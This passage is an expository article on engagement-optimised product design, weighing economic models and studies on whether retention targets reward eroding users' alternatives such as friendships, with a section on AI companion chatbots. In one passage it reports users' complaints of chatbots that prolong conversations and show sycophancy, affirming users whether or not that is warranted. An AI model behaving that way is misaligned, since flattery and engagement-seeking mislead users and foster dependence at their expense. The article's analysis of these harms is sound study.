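# Engagement-optimised product design and the incentive to displace users' alternatives

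## What engagement measures and what counts as displacing an alternative

Engagement-optimised product design means choosing a product's features, rankings or behaviour because tests show that they increase how much people use it or how many keep using it. The makers of social networks, video apps and games have worked this way for years, and some makers of AI chatbots now do too. Use can rise because a product serves people better than whatever they did before, or because their other ways of meeting the same need have declined and they lack an alternative. The dispute is over whether commercial pressure for engagement favours products that people depend on in this second way.

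### How a product team uses the numbers

*Engagement* is how much people use a product, which a firm can count in minutes, sessions, messages or days of use. *Retention* is the share of users who still use the product, or still pay for it, after a given time. *Churn* is the share who leave in a given period. If 100 people join in January and 70 are still there in February, one-month retention is 70% and churn is 30%.

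Firms often report daily and monthly active users (DAU and MAU). Snap's *2025 Annual Report* defines a daily active user of its messaging app Snapchat as a registered, logged-in person who visits at least once in a 24-hour period, and Snap counts each person only once a day. Someone who glances at one message therefore adds as much to the total as someone who stays for four hours, but the two differ in time spent.

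The industry uses "engagement" loosely. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, limits the term to actions on a single item, such as a click or seconds of watching. It classes daily active users, monthly active users and sessions as measures of retention, because they record an active choice to use the platform. The wider sense of engagement, total use, matters more for displacement because time spent on an app is taken from other activities, whichever items filled it.

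The same workshop report separates four things people might mean by "platforms maximise X". X may be a goal for the whole company, or a team's target over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who never received the new features. It may also be the number a team uses to decide whether to launch a feature after a test of a week or two, or a term in the ranking formula, such as the estimated chance that a given user clicks on a given post. So a firm can truthfully say that time spent is not a company goal while its teams still use it to decide launches.

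Those launch decisions usually rest on an *A/B test*, in which a team shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups over the same period and keeps the version that scores better on a chosen metric. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run more than 20,000 such tests a year, commonly with over a million users in each. About two-thirds of the ideas failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve. Because so many ideas fail, teams learn to trust the metric over their own taste, so the choice of metric does much to shape the product.

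Suppose a video app tests a change that makes the next video start by itself. The figures are invented:

| | Version A (old) | Version B (next video starts by itself) |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the group | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Still active in week two | 400,000 | 402,000 |
| Retention | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Churn | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Minutes per user per day | 30.0 | 30.3 |

The gap in retention is 0.4 percentage points, about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), so the team keeps version B. The extra 0.3 minutes is only 18 seconds per person per day, but across half a million people it comes to 2,500 hours a day. People would otherwise have spent that time on something else, such as another app, sleep, a phone call or a dull wait for a bus, but the table doesn't show which.

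Real gains in engagement are often a fraction of a percent. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, has more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day on it. *SWIM* (2026) reports that in a seven-day test there, a new component for ordering the feed raised time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. On a two-hour day, the added time is about 25 seconds per user, or about 2.8 million hours a day in total if the effect held for everyone. Pinterest, the image-saving site, also judges ranking changes by daily, weekly and monthly active users, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest test, with about 12 million people in each group, that raised active users by roughly 0.1%.

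Meta applies the same method to chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes week-long tests of the company's AI characters on two measures. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged, and "depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The best new models raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%, far more than changes to a mature feed tend to produce.

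Engagement can rise when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Bing that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The paper's remedy is to judge changes mainly by sessions per user, on the reasoning that satisfied people return more often. OpenAI reasons similarly about ChatGPT. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, but the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign of usefulness.

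That inference is fairly safe for a search engine, since a disappointed user can open a competitor in seconds. It is less safe when the alternatives are worse, because a person with nowhere else to take a problem will also return every day, even if they think the product is mediocre, and retention will be just as high. Short tests can also mislead about churn. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which churn can contradict a test's other success metric, even though better recommendations and more users go together in the long run.

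### Alternatives, and three levels of displacement

An *alternative* is any other way a user could meet the same need. The four kinds are rival products, offline activities, other people and the user's own skills. Someone who opens a video app after work could instead use another streaming service, read a novel, talk to a flatmate or play the guitar. Economists call the value of the best alternative the user's *outside option*. A person may open the same app out of boredom, for the news and to keep up with a cousin, and each of these needs has its own set of alternatives. Few alternatives are perfect substitutes, and people often keep an old one for part of what it did.

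*Displacement* occurs when using the product reduces the use, appeal or availability of an alternative. It happens at three levels, and researchers need different evidence for each.

The shallowest form of displacement is a shift in time. The user spends an hour on the app that used to go on phoning a friend, but the friend is still available and the user still likes the calls. Much of the older research concerns this kind of shift. *Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* traces the "displacement hypothesis" to work on internet use in general, before social media. The hypothesis held that solitary online entertainment takes time away from people offline, and that online contact is mostly with weak ties and does little for close ones. Time diaries and usage logs can detect a shift in time, as can the diversion ratio, which is the share of time given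 up on one product that goes to a particular other activity.

A user's preferences can also shift. The user could still ring a friend, but the call now feels like work. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes a participant who said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The study suggests that a partner who is always available and asks for nothing can make ordinary compromise seem less worthwhile. Her remark illustrates a shift in preference but is little evidence of how common it is. Counting minutes can miss such a shift entirely, since people go on making calls out of duty.

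At the deepest level, the alternative itself deteriorates or closes. A friend who no longer gets calls makes other plans, and people who stop using maps get worse at reading them. When a local newspaper loses its readers and shuts, people who never went online lose it too. No single reader can reverse that closure, whereas someone who has only changed how they spend their time can easily change back.

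*Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) describes similar stages for emotional support. People turn to a chatbot when they might have sought a human ("substitution"), human empathy comes to seem inadequate by comparison ("distortion"), and companies shift resources away from human care ("displacement", in a narrower sense of the word). The scheme is useful even without the paper's stronger claim that the process is inevitable. People can shift their time to a product for years without the alternative deteriorating.

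A good deal of heavy use displaces nothing. A product may *supplement* an alternative, as when two friends who have dinner every week also message in between, or *fill a gap* where the user had no alternative. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika mostly described their chatbots in these terms, and 14 of the 15 Replika users named something the app gave them that people often could not give consistently. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most used the chatbot when no therapist was available, or for worries that seemed too small to bring to a friend. One could not afford the $200 that therapy would have cost.

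Gap-filling and displacement are easy to confuse in survey data, because both produce heavy users with few other supports. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* argues that, contrary to the usual account, people use social media to keep in touch after face-to-face contact has fallen for other reasons. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people with less human support were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, though the size of a person's social network did not predict how intensively they used it overall.

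A product that first fills a gap can later displace an alternative. For example, someone on a waiting list for therapy might talk to a chatbot in the meantime, then give up their place when one becomes available. They had no therapist when they started using the chatbot, but without it they would have one by now. The right comparison is with the alternatives a person would have had without the product, which may be more than they had when they signed up. This makes displacement hard to measure, because nobody observes what the same user would have done without the product.

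### Load-bearing products and the removal test

A product is *load-bearing* if its removal would leave a need unmet because the user's alternatives have lapsed. The test is to ask what the user would do tomorrow if it were gone. A product that fills a gap, where the user had no alternative to begin with, is not load-bearing in this sense, even though losing it can hurt badly. Nor is a video service load-bearing for someone who watches it three hours a day but would happily switch to television, because the need would still be met.

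The test has to specify whether one product disappears or the whole category does. If one map app vanished, most drivers would quickly install a competitor. If every map app vanished, a taxi driver who learned the city before smartphones would manage, but a driver who has always followed an app's directions might not get to work on time. The second driver depends on having a map app, but not on any particular one. They may use it for only ten minutes a day, so measuring time spent would not reveal the dependence.

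The effect of losing a group chat depends on who loses access. If a class chat closed for everyone, the parents would probably move to another service within days. If only one parent lost access, the others would keep using the chat, and that parent would miss the message about the school trip. Other parents used to call, or the school sent a paper note, but these alternatives lapsed when everybody else assumed the chat had reached every parent.

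Whether a chatbot used for advice displaces an alternative depends on the user. One user still rings her sister most weeks and would turn to her if the chatbot were gone, so it is a supplement. Another has never had anyone to ring. A third used to ring his sister but gradually stopped, and would now find the call awkward. Only for him has the chatbot replaced an alternative, though all three may send the same number of messages. The distinction is seldom this clear when a real user loses a chatbot. One participant followed by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic persona in ChatGPT when OpenAI changed the underlying model. He tried to rebuild the persona on another platform and got "a xerox of a Xerox". The other platform was not an adequate alternative for him, but his account does not show whether he had lost human alternatives because of the chatbot or had never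 had them.

A person may also act quite differently on the first morning without a product than they do a month later, once they have relearned a route or repaired a friendship.

### The product's effect and the incentive's effect

Throughout the debate, people ask whether the product displaces alternatives and whether the commercial incentive causes the displacement. They often treat evidence on one question as evidence on the other.

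A free map built by volunteers, with no advertisements and no growth target, could erode its users' sense of direction as much as a commercial one. That would be displacement without an engagement incentive. Conversely, a firm could run engagement tests every day and gain only minutes that users would otherwise have spent idle, such as at bus stops. In the video example above, comparing users with similar people who never installed the app would show the product's effect. The incentive's effect is the difference between version B, which the team kept because it scored better on engagement, and version A, which it dropped. If B's extra 18 seconds came out of time on other apps, the incentive has displaced some use of those apps. If they came out of conversations at home, and hundreds of later tests had the same effect, the incentive would have displaced a good deal of conversation.

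Studies that answer both questions at once are rare. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate from an experiment with about 2,000 American adults that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is strong evidence that people use these products more than they would choose to, but it does not show which alternatives those 48 minutes displaced, or how much of the excess came from features that firms selected for engagement. They call it a key challenge to distinguish addictive features from ones that are "simply engaging". Vecchione and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the reliance they describe. Their participants complained of chatbots that kept prolonging conversations and of *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to affirm the user whether or not that is warranted. But interviews with users cannot establish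 what a firm would have built if it had pursued a different target.

Views on whether optimising for engagement displaces users' alternatives fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that a firm that keeps whatever raises engagement and retention will end up keeping designs that weaken users' alternatives, even if nobody intends it, because people with nowhere else to go stay. The second holds that heavy use mostly reflects value, and that competition is working as it should when people drop a worse option for a better one. The third holds that the answer depends on how a firm earns its money, what it measures and what harms it is liable for.

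## The case that engagement targets reward displacement

People keep using a product for as long as it is worth more to them than their best alternative. Retention therefore rises if the product gets better or if the alternative gets worse, and a team that looks only at retention can't tell which has happened. The case that engagement targets reward displacement combines this ambiguity with the claim that heavy use of a product often makes users' alternatives worse.

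### An illustration

In a hypothetical example, an app is worth 11 a month to someone whose best alternative, evenings with friends, is worth 10. She switches to the app, and the friendships she now neglects lose 10% of their value each month.

| Months since she switched | Value of the app | Value of the alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
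| 6 | 11 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

After six months the firm could degrade the app to 6, say by filling it with advertisements, and she would still stay, because 6 is more than 5.3. But her evenings were worth 10 before, so she would now be losing 4 a month compared with her old life. She gained 1 a month for the first six months, and six weeks of these losses would cancel that gain.

If the value of her friendships had stayed at 10, the firm would have had to raise the app's value to 15.7 to create the same gap. That is hard because most ideas for improving a product fail when teams test them, whereas the decline of her friendships costs the firm nothing.

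Engagement targets can reward displacement even if nobody at the firm intends it. Some changes that win A/B tests make the app more useful, but others, such as a notification timed for the early evening, mostly take time from users' other activities.

However, in a two-week test her friendships would lose only about 5% of their value, too little to have much effect on whether she stays, while the extra minutes on the app would show up at once. Short tests therefore favour features that take up users' time, and the decline of users' alternatives follows later as a side effect. A firm that compares groups of users over six months or a year would record that decline as better retention and reward it directly. In this respect, long-run retention may be a worse target than clicks or minutes, although it is usually considered a healthier one.

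The illustration assumes that the alternative deteriorates when one person neglects it, which is often true of friendships and skills but not of a public library or a rival streaming service. It also assumes that she never sees her friends in the meantime and that no other app is worth more than 6 to her.

The least controversial step is that firms do better when alternatives are worse. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models AI search tools that show advertisements with their answers. In the model, when the outside alternatives improve, users engage less with the answers and short-term advertising revenue falls. However, the model takes the quality of those alternatives as given, so the firm cannot weaken them. Kohavi and colleagues compare the Bing bug to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors, which can happen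 only while there are competitors.

### Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms

A platform can gain by making itself worse even if nobody's alternatives deteriorate. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows how this can happen in a model with one consumer and any number of free platforms. Each platform first chooses how "addictive" to be by setting a level *d* of zero or more. The consumer sees these choices, joins as many platforms as she likes, and divides her attention among them. A platform's revenue is the attention it receives, as with a service that sells advertising.

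A user who gives attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d* gets utility *u(a, d)*. Her payoff is the sum of these utilities over the platforms she has joined, minus *C*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. *C* rises with her total attention, which can't exceed *A*.

The argument depends on how addictiveness, *d*, affects *u*. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a higher *d* lowers the value of joining, because it reduces utility at every level of use, but raises the marginal value of attention, which is what the consumer gains from one more minute once she has joined. They mention the double ticks that tell WhatsApp users when someone has read a message. A person might prefer a messaging service without them, yet reply faster and more often on one that has them. The consumer would rather join less addictive platforms, but after joining she spends more time on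 the more addictive ones. Each platform therefore raises *d* as far as it usefully can without putting her off joining.

A rival gives the consumer another place to spend her time, so a platform has to offer more to persuade her to join. But competition also gives each platform a reason to draw her time away from the other. When attention is scarce, the second effect is stronger. Suppose she would use up all her available attention even on a platform with no addictive features. A monopolist then gains nothing by adding them, and in the model it doesn't. With two platforms, each can take time from the other by being slightly more addictive. Both do so, and she spends the same total attention on two worse services.

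Ichihashi and Kim plot one case, in which *u* = 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*) and each unit of attention costs 0.5. Solving it at three levels of the cap gives these results:

| Attention cap | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | Consumer's payoff, one platform | Consumer's payoff, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | 0.307 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.072 |
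| 2.0 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |

At a cap of 0.6 the consumer does better with a monopoly. Two platforms with no addictive features would have given her 0.218, so the contest for her minutes destroys about half of what she could have had. At a cap of 1.0 the monopolist has more attention to go after, and it degrades the service until she is indifferent between joining and staying away. A second platform now helps her. The balance tips at a cap of about 0.81. By 2.0 she has enough time for both platforms at their most addictive, so each behaves like a monopolist. (That last result depends on the constant cost of attention.)

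Whether attention is actually scarce in this sense is an empirical question. Ichihashi and Kim suggest reading the cap as a measure of how much addictive features can still increase a person's total use. If new features mostly shift time between apps, the market resembles the top row of the table. If they mostly take time from sleep and conversation, it resembles the lower rows, where competition between platforms does less harm but users have more offline time to lose.

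The model also shows why limits on use can help. Ichihashi and Kim call such a limit a digital curfew, and give the example of the SMART Act, a proposed American law to limit time on social media. In the table, cutting the cap from 2.0 to 1.0 with two platforms nearly halves addictiveness and raises the consumer's payoff from 0 to 0.072, although she spends half as much time online. The platforms have less to gain from increasing her total use, so they degrade the service less. They still try to take time from each other, and no cap on total use brings addictiveness down to zero when two or more platforms compete, though a suitable cap on each platform would. One person can't get these benefits by limiting her own use, because her choice alone won't change how platforms design their services.

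Even the platforms may want a common limit on addictiveness. If addictive features are expensive enough to add, all the platforms would earn more under such a limit, since each spends money on features that mainly offset its rivals'. A flat price unrelated to use would remove the motive to add addictive features.

Two assumptions limit what the model can support. First, it covers only features that people would rather a product lacked. When Ichihashi and Kim instead assume that a feature raises both the value of joining and the marginal value of attention, as a better recommendation might, competition improves the service. Second, a consumer who joins nothing gets a payoff of zero, however long she has been a user. A platform can therefore take away everything she gains from joining, but can't leave her worse off than if she had never joined. The user in the illustration does end up worse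 off, with 6 instead of the 10 she used to have, but only because her alternative declined after she switched.

### Switching costs and habits

Economists have studied a related problem, switching costs, for decades. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these to any investment specific to one seller that the customer would have to repeat with another, such as learning a software package. A neglected friendship similarly discourages a user from leaving an app, because she would have to rebuild the friendship before her evenings were worth 10 again. But an ordinary switching cost leaves the rival product as good as ever, whereas she may feel the loss of a friendship even while she is still happily using the app, for instance when she needs a lift to hospital.

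*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the standard model of how sellers exploit switching costs. Suppose it costs any seller 10 to serve a customer in each of two periods, and it would cost the customer 4 to change sellers in between. In the second period, her seller can charge just under 14, because switching to a rival that charges 10 would cost her 14 in total. Sellers anticipate this profit, so they compete for it in the first period and bid the opening price down to 6. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". They add that a seller can exploit captive customers just as well with low quality as with high prices, and low quality is the form that matters for a free app. Switching costs don't have to be large or financial. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of viewing records in which 72% of television viewers behaved as if they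 faced a cost of switching channels.

Switching-cost models usually take the cost as fixed, but models of addiction show how past use could increase it. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), a person carries a stock *S* of "consumption capital" from past use. The stock grows with current consumption *c* and fades at a rate δ, so its rate of change is *c* − δ*S*, leaving aside any deliberate spending to change it. For a harmful good, a larger stock makes the same amount of consumption less satisfying (tolerance). The good is potentially addictive for that person if consuming more now leads them to consume more later (reinforcement).

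In Becker and Murphy's model of addiction, the stock could stand for a user's neglect of alternatives to an app. Each evening on the app adds to the stock, and time away reduces it by letting friendships recover. A large stock makes life worse overall and also makes another evening on the app more appealing than going out. Becker and Murphy weren't writing about apps, but they listed television among the things people get addicted to, along with work, music, religion and other people. An addiction in their sense can also be good for the person who has it.

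Their addicts look ahead. A rational user weighs the "full price" of consumption, which is the money price plus the value of any future harm. In their simplest version, a person is potentially addicted when

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, α_cS is how much past use adds to the appeal of present use, and −α_SS is how quickly the harm from past use grows. The more heavily someone discounts the future, the more easily they meet the condition, and someone who ignores the future altogether meets it whenever past use adds anything to the appeal of present use.

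When the pull is strong, there can be a tipping point, with people just below it drifting towards abstaining and people just above it towards heavy use. Becker and Murphy use this to explain how a divorce or a lost job can start a lasting addiction. If apps work in the same way, a feature that adds only seconds a day on average could have a much larger effect on the few users near the tipping point, which the average would hide.

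None of this predicts how far firms will go. *Monopoly and Oligopoly Provision of Addictive Goods* (Driskill and McCafferty, 2001) models Becker and Murphy's consumers in markets with one seller or a few. The long-run outcomes vary widely with the parameters, and in some of them firms sell more than the efficient amount.

### Would users demand compensation in advance?

A user who foresaw this might refuse to join, or ask for something up front. Suppose the woman in the illustration expects the app to be worth 11 a month for six months and then 6 a month for a year. Her total would be 138, compared with 180 from eighteen months of evenings with her friends. To make up the difference of 42, the app would have to be worth 18 a month for the first six months. She could also keep seeing her friends often enough to stop the decline, which seems much easier.

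In Farrell and Klemperer's simple model, a customer doesn't need foresight to be compensated for a later price rise. She pays 6 and then 14, or 20 in all, exactly what she would have paid without any switching cost, because sellers who can see the later profit give it to her in advance through a lower initial price. On this view, the early years of many free products, with few advertisements and plenty of features, are the compensation.

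This objection is serious where products have prices and firms compete hard for new customers, but weaker for free products. If serving someone costs almost nothing, a switching cost of 4 implies an opening price of −4, and as Farrell and Klemperer point out, very low opening prices attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. Firms may instead spend the money on marketing, which does nothing for the user. Klemperer reads the theory as implying that switching costs usually raise profits and reduce welfare, though at the time he found little convincing evidence outside the laboratory.

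Users may also fail to foresee that using a product will worsen their alternatives. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) presents a model closer to displacement than Ichihashi and Kim's. A customer can buy a good once or twice. If she buys it the first time, a second purchase tends to appeal to her more, and the value of her outside option falls from zero to below zero. When customers understand this, the firm's best contract charges each unit at cost and adds a fixed fee. When they are even slightly naive about it, and the firm knows, the best contract makes the first unit cheap and the second expensive. This pricing pattern persists under perfect competition, although the fixed fee falls.

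Naivety doesn't always hurt the customer in Triviza's model. If the pleasure of the habit outweighs the damage, she gets more from the contract than she expected when she signed it. If the damage is greater, she overvalues the contract and the firm can exploit her. So it matters whether a product mostly builds a taste or mostly erodes her alternatives, which can't be determined from theory.

Far-sighted users can also defend themselves by influencing what the product shows them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose deliberate side commits in advance to a way of engaging, and a platform that adapts to it. A viewer might resolve to skip every celebrity video, however tempting, until the feed stops offering them. But people with self-control problems find such resolutions hard to keep.

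Even full compensation for what a product displaces would go only to the user. A friend the user no longer calls also loses something, and no app was competing to have that friend as a customer.

### Would rivals share the gain?

A firm that weakens its users' alternatives may also help its competitors. If the woman in the illustration loses touch with her friends, she needs another way to fill her evenings, but she could choose something other than this app. A rival worth 9 to her would also stop the firm from degrading its own product to 6. It seems to follow that no single firm has much reason to invest in weakening friendships, since it would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit.

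That is a good argument against a deliberate campaign. But no firm needs to spend money on weakening an alternative if taking users' time, which every firm already wants to do, weakens it anyway. Ichihashi and Kim compare their platforms' behaviour to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared field because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Here the shared field is users' attention. Competition limits how bad a product can get, but it doesn't protect the offline alternatives that all the firms draw time from. With strong competition she keeps an app worth 9 or more and still loses her friends. If the app is worth 11, she remains slightly better off, by her own reckoning, for as long as the competition lasts.

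The share of the gain a firm keeps depends on whether people become attached to its particular product or to that kind of product in general. Pareschi and Lopez (2024), in *Curbing Habit Formation*, separated the two for cigarettes in Uruguay. In 2009 the government banned companies from selling more than one product under the same brand name, which forced about 40% of products off the market. Smokers who lost their usual cigarette were still addicted but no longer had a product to be loyal to. From these smokers' choices, and from how people responded to large tax changes, Pareschi and Lopez estimate that current smokers would pay nearly twice the average price for any cigarette and more than three times the average price for their usual one.

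So any seller could benefit from a large part of the dependence, though another large part was tied to one product. Nicotine is a drug, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions for apps. The study does show that the objection is weaker in more concentrated markets. The biggest Uruguayan company sold about 75% of cigarettes, so it could expect to keep most of the benefit of addiction to cigarettes in general. Pareschi and Lopez also simulated weaker habits, and found that companies invested less in attracting new smokers because each was worth less to them later.

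Companion chatbots may tie people more closely to one product than a video app does, because the company stores the history of the relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, quotes one user who found most of the older chats missing and another who copied old conversations into a second account to continue with the same characters. Even if a competitor offered an equally good chatbot, it would not be the same one. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) argues that in this market "depth of attachment functions as lock-in", so the firm with the most indispensable companion has the most durable monopoly. The essay offers no measurements to support this prediction about incentives, and it mentions that users could reduce this lock-in by running a companion on their own hardware.

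### Would a firm protect users it wants back tomorrow?

People who feel worse after using a product may stop using it, and a firm that cares about next year's retention has reason to avoid that. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) formalises this objection. In its model, an app chooses what to show a user at each visit. Every item brings in some revenue and raises or lowers her satisfaction, and the more satisfied she is, the more likely she is to keep using the app. Once she has left, the app can't influence her, and "friction" makes her less likely to use it again than if she had never left.

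Friction reduces the app's revenue, but it can also lead the app to treat users better. When lost users are hard to win back, a small gain in satisfaction is worth more, so the app's best policy may be to give up revenue now to keep users happy. Engagement can then be higher than it would be with less friction. The model supports the idea that a patient firm gives up short-term revenue out of self-interest.

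It also shows that the restraint fails when users have nowhere else to go. The firm looks after its users because their satisfaction affects whether they come back. A user without alternatives comes back anyway, so the firm has less reason to spend anything on keeping her satisfied. On the day the woman in the illustration switched to the app, the firm would have lost her if it had cut the app's value by more than 1. Six months later, it could cut the value by 5.7 before she left. The restraint therefore protects new users with good alternatives more than it protects users who depend on the product.

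Firms may also find out late that their product is serving users badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model in which people's choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection, so users can have long sessions and get very little out of them. A platform can make a series of changes that steadily raise engagement, and see only good results until one of them makes people quit "cold turkey".

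With enough data, a firm might learn to stop just short of that point. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) describes a simulator, built from large-scale viewing records, that is mainly meant to help platforms and regulators reduce addiction. The paper identifies similar content as a main cause of fatigue and suggests that more varied recommendations reduce addictive behaviour. But it also notes that a company could use the simulator to schedule videos so that adults stay for the long term without burning out.

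A firm that did this would protect its users from burnout, because burnout makes people leave. It would have no such reason to protect their friendships, since people who have lost touch with their friends are more likely to stay.

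## The case that heavy use reflects value and fair competition

Defenders of popular apps see high retention as evidence that users value them. People have many ways to spend an evening and nobody makes them open Instagram, so if they keep opening it, they probably prefer it to the alternatives. They add that every successful product displaces something. When recorded music arrived, people spent fewer evenings at the family piano, and few people think gramophone makers did anything wrong.

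### Use as a sign of value

Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they value than their opinions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relied on it in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict children. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, quote his "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". He said Meta had dropped its goals for time spent in favour of utility. According to the Daily Journal, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

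Zuckerberg reasons about AI in much the same way. In *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Meta steers its AI assistant by what users report, what they say they want and their "revealed preferences".

The lawyer also asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," he replied, adding that he didn't think it applied. The question matters because heavy use doesn't prove that a product is valuable, even if value can increase use. Still, revealed preference is a reasonable place to start. Anyone who rejects it has to explain how an outsider knows that someone would have been better off spending an hour on something other than short videos.

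### Time as the scarce resource

The economist Gary Becker supplied the theory behind this position in "A Theory of the Allocation of Time" (1965). In his account, people combine goods with time to produce what they want, as a cook combines groceries with an hour in the kitchen to make a meal. Anything that takes time, even if it is free, therefore means giving up something else the person could have done with that time.

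*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to Facebook and Instagram. In its model, the full price of a minute on an app is the sum of the value of the user's time, any charge in money and the annoyance of the advertisements. An activity is *time-intensive* if time makes up most of its full price.

Suppose an hour of someone's free time is worth $10 to him. A two-hour board game at home then has a full price of $20, all of it time, and a two-hour film with a $15 ticket has a full price of $35. Now his favourite app fills up with advertisements and he uses it less. He has more time to spare, so an hour of it is worth less to him, say $8. The board game falls to $16, a drop of 20%, while the film falls to $31, a drop of 11%. Other things equal, he shifts towards the activity that uses mostly time. (If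 he could always sell the spare hour to an employer at a fixed wage, its value wouldn't fall and this effect would vanish.)

Time-intensive activities can therefore compete strongly even if they have little in common. Goodman and colleagues mention cooking dinner and looking after children as possible competitors of social media. When they paid people to cut back on Facebook or Instagram, participants spent most of the freed time on offline activities and on apps other than social networks. A federal court also took a broad view of the market in November 2025, when it ruled for Meta in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case. The commission has appealed the decision.

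If everything that takes time competes with everything else, no app has users to itself, and displacement is an ordinary result of having only 24 hours in a day. But in Becker's theory, one activity can substitute for another just by taking up the time, even if it doesn't meet the same need. If a father spends less time with his children because of an app, the app counts as a substitute for childcare in this sense, though his children may not find it an adequate replacement.

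### What users would have to be paid

The most concrete evidence for the value view is an estimate of *consumer surplus*, which is how much more a product is worth to its users than they pay for it. Facebook and Instagram are free to use, so Goodman and colleagues created a price. For four weeks, they offered randomly chosen users $4 for each hour they cut from their use, so each hour on the app cost those users $4 in lost payments.

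Facebook use fell by 56 minutes a day compared with a control group, or 14 minutes for each dollar of the hourly price. If demand follows a straight line, someone who starts at 75 minutes a day would stop using Facebook at a price of about $5.39 an hour. The value to her of each minute she gives up rises from almost nothing for the first to about nine cents for the last. Her surplus is the area of the triangle under that line, which is half of 1.25 hours times $5.39, or $3.37 a day.

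| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use at no charge | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Fall in daily use at $4 an hour | 56 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Implied hourly price at which use stops | $5.39 | $5.35 |
| Consumer surplus per day | $3.37 | $2.10 |
| Cost of advertisements to the user per day | $0.68 | $0.19 |

The last row uses data from a group of users to whom Meta has shown no advertisements since 2013. They spend about 9% more time on Facebook than other users, and about 4% more on Instagram. Goodman and colleagues calculated the hourly price that would reduce use as much as the advertisements do. By this estimate, Facebook captures about 17% of the value it creates for users and Instagram about 8%, and users keep the rest. These shares are hard to reconcile with the view that Meta extracts as much as it can from captive users, though the calculation treats advertisements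 as the only drawback of using the apps.

The researchers worked for Meta in the antitrust case, and four of the nine are at Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy. Meta did not fund the paper. Its Facebook figure is about $1,240 a year, close to the roughly $1,300 that Hunt Allcott and three co-authors found for the median user in 2020, so the litigation work gives little reason to doubt the size of the estimate. The straight line is an assumption, although the advertising experiments fit it fairly well. Nobody faced a price above $4, so the true average could be higher if a few people would refuse far larger sums.

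A more serious problem is that consumer surplus, like retention, rises when users' alternatives decline. In the earlier illustration, the woman whose friendships faded would have reported a surplus of 1 a month at first and 5.7 six months later, although the app had not improved. A large surplus shows that people would miss the product if they lost it tomorrow, but this could be because it serves them well or because they have come to rely on it as their alternatives declined.

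### Whether heavy users had an alternative to lose

Defenders answer that heavy users often had no alternative to displace. On this *compensation* argument, people turn to a product because they are already lonely or troubled, and researchers who blame the product for heavy users' lack of friends have cause and effect reversed.

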